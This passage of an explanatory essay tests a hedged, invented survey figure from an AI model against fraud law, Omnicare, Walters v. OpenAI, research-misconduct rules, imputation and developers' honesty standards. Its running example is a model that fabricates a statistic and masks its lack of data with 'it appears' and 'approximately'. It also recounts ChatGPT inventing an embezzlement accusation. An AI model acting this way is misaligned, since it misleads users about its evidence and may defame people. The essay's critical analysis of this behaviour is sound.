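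- He lacks the confidence in its accuracy that he states or implies.
- He knows that he doesn't have the basis that he states or implies.

The last condition can make a statement fraudulent even if the speaker believes it and expresses the right amount of confidence. Suppose a seller is fairly sure that a house has no damp. If he says "it appears from the survey that there's no damp" when nobody has surveyed the house, his confidence is no defence. Because the condition includes the word "implies", leaving out "from the survey" wouldn't protect him either if a buyer would still assume that someone had checked.

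Apart from the speaker's state of mind, the survey answer meets this condition, and the open guess with its admission doesn't.

These rules are hard to apply to AI because judges developed them for people. The speaker must know that he lacks a basis for the statement, although reckless indifference to the truth is enough, according to the exam-preparation company Varsity Tutors, so deliberate ignorance won't protect him. If the speaker is the company that runs the model, it knows that some answers will be invented but not which ones. A victim would also have to show that she reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result, so few invented survey results would reach a court.

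### When "we believe" is misleading

The U.S. Supreme Court considered a hedged statement in *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied pharmacy services to nursing home residents, sold shares to the public in December 2005. In its registration statement, the document US law requires for such a sale, it said it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later accused Omnicare of taking illegal payments from drug manufacturers, and pension funds that had bought the shares sued.

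The Court held that an opinion isn't an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. But Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Clarifies Liability for Statements* (2015) lists three ways in which a company can still be liable:

| Ground for liability | Equivalent in the survey case |
|---|---|
| The speaker doesn't hold the opinion | "I believe 40% agreed", from a model that takes the share to be 70% |
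| The opinion contains a false statement of fact | "Going by the organisers' count, I believe 40% agreed", when the model has seen no count |
| The speaker leaves out a fact, which makes the opinion misleading | "I believe 40% agreed", without the admission that the model has no data |

The last ground is the most useful here. The Court's example, as the law firm Seyfarth reports, is "We believe our conduct is lawful." If the company says this without having consulted a lawyer, the statement could be misleadingly incomplete even though the company believes it. Investors expect a company to have looked into the question before giving an opinion on it in such a document.

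"It appears" makes a stronger claim to evidence than "we believe", so if "we believe" can imply an inquiry, "it appears" surely can too. The law on registration statements also doesn't require investors to prove that the company meant to deceive them, which makes the Court's reasoning easier to apply to a model than section 526. The question is whether a reasonable reader would assume something false about the basis for the opinion.

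Whether a qualified statement implies a basis depends on the setting. Justice Elena Kagan, who wrote the opinion, contrasted registration statements with the baseless, off-the-cuff judgements that people share in daily life. Someone chatting with an assistant about a cycle lane may take "I think 40% agreed" as just such a judgement. But if the assistant has a search tool, or the user has asked for a briefing, the same words suggest that it has looked for the result.

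Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council* (2015) explains that under Omnicare, a company needn't disclose every fact it knows that bears on its opinion. By the same reasoning, a model wouldn't have to list every weakness of its base rate. But it would have to mention that it had never seen the survey, because the user would otherwise assume it had.

### A warning on every answer

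Chat services usually display a notice that the AI can make mistakes. If that notice counted as a hedge, every invented figure would count as hedged. A Georgia court considered the effect of such warnings in *Walters v. OpenAI*, decided in May 2025.

Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. Several attempts failed before ChatGPT produced a fictitious summary that accused a radio host, Mark Walters, of embezzlement (Tedone, 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*). Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

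Under Georgia law, the plaintiff had to show that a reader could reasonably understand the statement as describing actual facts about him. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (Goldman, 2025) quotes the court's finding that a reasonable user in Riehl's position wouldn't have believed the statement without trying to verify it. Riehl had seen repeated warnings and knew from experience that ChatGPT invented things. He also knew that the lawsuit he had asked about was more recent than the model's information, and he established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

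The court also ruled against Walters because he hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault, and because he admitted that he had suffered no actual damages. He argued that OpenAI was negligent in releasing ChatGPT because it knew ChatGPT would make things up. The court replied that this reasoning would make a developer liable for every error, however careful the developer had been.

The decision doesn't establish that a disclaimer by itself keeps invented facts from being defamatory, because Riehl was unusually well informed and had specific reasons to distrust this answer. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* adds that the court had earlier refused, without explanation, to dismiss the case, although OpenAI had already argued that Riehl couldn't have understood the statement as defamatory. Goldman points out that if disclaimers were enough on their own, lawsuits of this kind would be pointless.

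According to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI*, OpenAI also suggested more broadly that ChatGPT's outputs can never really count as fact because they are "probabilistic". That reasoning would apply just as much to a correct answer about the capital of France. People use these systems to find out facts, and the way a system produces a sentence doesn't change how they read it.

A general warning and a hedge on a particular claim give the reader different information. Suppose 90% of a model's answers are right, and a user who heeds the warning gives each answer a 90% chance of being right. Her estimate will be accurate on average but far too high for "40% agreed", which has a 2% chance. The warning appears next to right and wrong answers alike, so it can't help her tell them apart, and its AUROC, the measure used earlier for this, is exactly 0.5.

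The statement "I have no data on this survey" is useful because it applies to this answer and not to most others. A general warning may still protect a company from a claim like Walters's, since defamation law deals with harm to the reputation of the person described. The survey figure affects nobody's reputation, but the user may act on it, and a notice under every answer gives her no particular reason to check this one.

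### Made-up data in research

US federal policy defines research misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and fabrication as "making up data or results and recording or reporting them". A finding of misconduct also requires that the researcher departed significantly from accepted practice and acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, so honest error doesn't count.

Writing "approximately" in front of an invented figure makes no difference under this definition, which concerns where the data came from, not how precisely the researcher states them. The word can even make a fabrication harder to detect. When 25 people answer a survey, the share who agree must be a multiple of 4%, so a reviewer can tell that "41%" is wrong but not that "approximately 41%" is.

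"It appears" doesn't help either, since readers expect a researcher who hedges to have results.

The rule applies to people. If a researcher asks a model for the survey result and puts its invented answer in a paper, investigators would have to decide whether she made an honest mistake or was reckless. She would have trouble calling it an honest mistake if she knew that models invent figures and had seen no source, especially if the model had called the figure a guess.

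Scientists do make up numbers legitimately, and the way they do it is instructive. Suppose 1,000 people returned the survey form but 100 of them skipped the question about the cycle lane. A statistician can fill in the missing answers, a technique called imputation. In multiple imputation, which the statistician Donald Rubin developed, she fills in the blanks several times, using the answers of similar respondents and some random variation. Each completed set of forms gives an estimate of the share who agreed, and she reports the average. Its variance is:

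*T* = *W* + (1 + 1/*m*) × *B*

Here *m* is the number of completed sets, *W* is the average of the variances the estimates would have if all the answers were real, and *B* is the variance between the estimates. Suppose five sets give 39.6, 39.9, 40.1, 40.4 and 40.5%. The average is 40.1%. *W* is about 2.40 and *B* is 0.135, so *T* is 2.40 + 1.2 × 0.135, or about 2.56. Including *B* raises the standard error from √*W*, about 1.55 percentage points, to √*T*, about 1.60.

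The imputed answers are invented in a sense, since nobody gave them, but the statistician derives them from real answers, says so, and increases the margin of error to allow for them. In the survey case, the model has no forms from which to fill in the rest. If it used the five-person base rate instead, the standard error would be about 22 points, which is far more uncertainty than "approximately 40%" conveys.

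Simulation can be honest without any real respondents. A researcher might have a model play 1,000 imaginary residents and find that 400 of them support a cycle lane. "40% of the simulated residents supported the lane" is then a true report. Without the word "simulated", it becomes a fabricated survey result, even if the researcher writes "approximately 40%".

### What developers require of their models

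AI developers can require more than the law does, because they don't have to justify punishing anyone. In Claude's constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to have calibrated uncertainty based on evidence and sound reasoning, and to acknowledge uncertainty or lack of knowledge when relevant. A model that always answers 40% may be expressing its confidence accurately when it states the figure plainly, but it falls short of this standard because no evidence supports that confidence.

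The constitution's ban on technically true but misleading statements also covers deceptive framing and selective emphasis. It rules out the earlier defences of "it appears" (that the organisers' tally sheet makes it appear so) and "approximately" (that some interval around 40% contains the true share). However, Anthropic wrote that Claude should never *try* to create false impressions, so a model that misleads without trying might not breach that clause, although it would still breach the one on lack of knowledge.

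Anthropic limits these rules to sincere assertions. They don't apply when the user and Claude both understand that a statement doesn't directly express Claude's own views, as in a persuasive essay or a role-play. So Claude can supply a made-up percentage for a mock-up if the user asks for one. OpenAI also allows invented statistics in its example of a satirical article.

In its Model Spec, OpenAI tells models to express uncertainty when doing so would, or should, affect what the user does. The survey answer partly does this, since it sounds uncertain. But "it appears" suggests that the user should look for a better source, without making clear that she doesn't have one yet, as "I have no data" would. OpenAI also prohibits deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding, and the lack of any data is such information. Like Anthropic's "try", the word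 "deliberately" leaves some doubt about whether the rule covers a model that had no such purpose.

OpenAI judged that the hedge on the wrong MD5 hash made the violation less serious but didn't excuse it. That settles most of that doubt, and the survey answer should be judged the same way.

The two companies' standards can differ on an open guess. OpenAI ranks a hedged wrong answer below no answer, and "my guess is 40%" would be wrong 98% of the time with the five-person base rate. So under OpenAI's ranking, the model should decline to name a figure or say something more likely to be true, such as "probably less than half". Anthropic's honesty rules don't count a wrong guess against Claude if Claude describes the guess accurately. The standards differ because OpenAI's ranking measures outcomes, not honesty.

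### Why the verdicts differ

For the same sentence, "it appears that approximately 40% agreed", the verdicts are as follows:

| Standard | What matters most | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Lying (Marsili) | What the speaker believes | Probably not a lie if the model has no view about the figure |
| Bullshit (Fallis's version, without beliefs) | Whether the speaker has the evidence that people expect | Bullshit |
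| Section 526 | Belief, confidence and basis | Fraudulent only if the speaker knows that the basis is missing |
| Omnicare | What a reasonable reader would assume about the inquiry | Misleading in a formal setting |
| Research misconduct | Where the data came from | Made-up data, but misconduct only if a researcher is at fault |
| Anthropic's constitution | What the model conveys about the world and its grounds | A breach |
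| OpenAI's Model Spec | What the model conveys, and how it affects the user | A violation, but less serious than the plain answer |

The standards that excuse the model do so because of its state of mind, or because nobody can establish what that is, and never because of the hedge alone. It makes sense for fraud law and misconduct rules to require knowledge or intent, because they can take people's money or end their careers, which would be unfair to a researcher who made an honest mistake.

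This reason doesn't apply when a developer decides how its model should answer. Correcting a model that innocently invented a figure does it no comparable injustice, and the user needs protection whether or not the model meant harm. Developers could therefore adopt section 526's rule against implying a basis the speaker doesn't have, but drop the requirement that the speaker know the basis is missing. The revised rule would cover the survey answer without anyone having to decide whether the model was trying to deceive.
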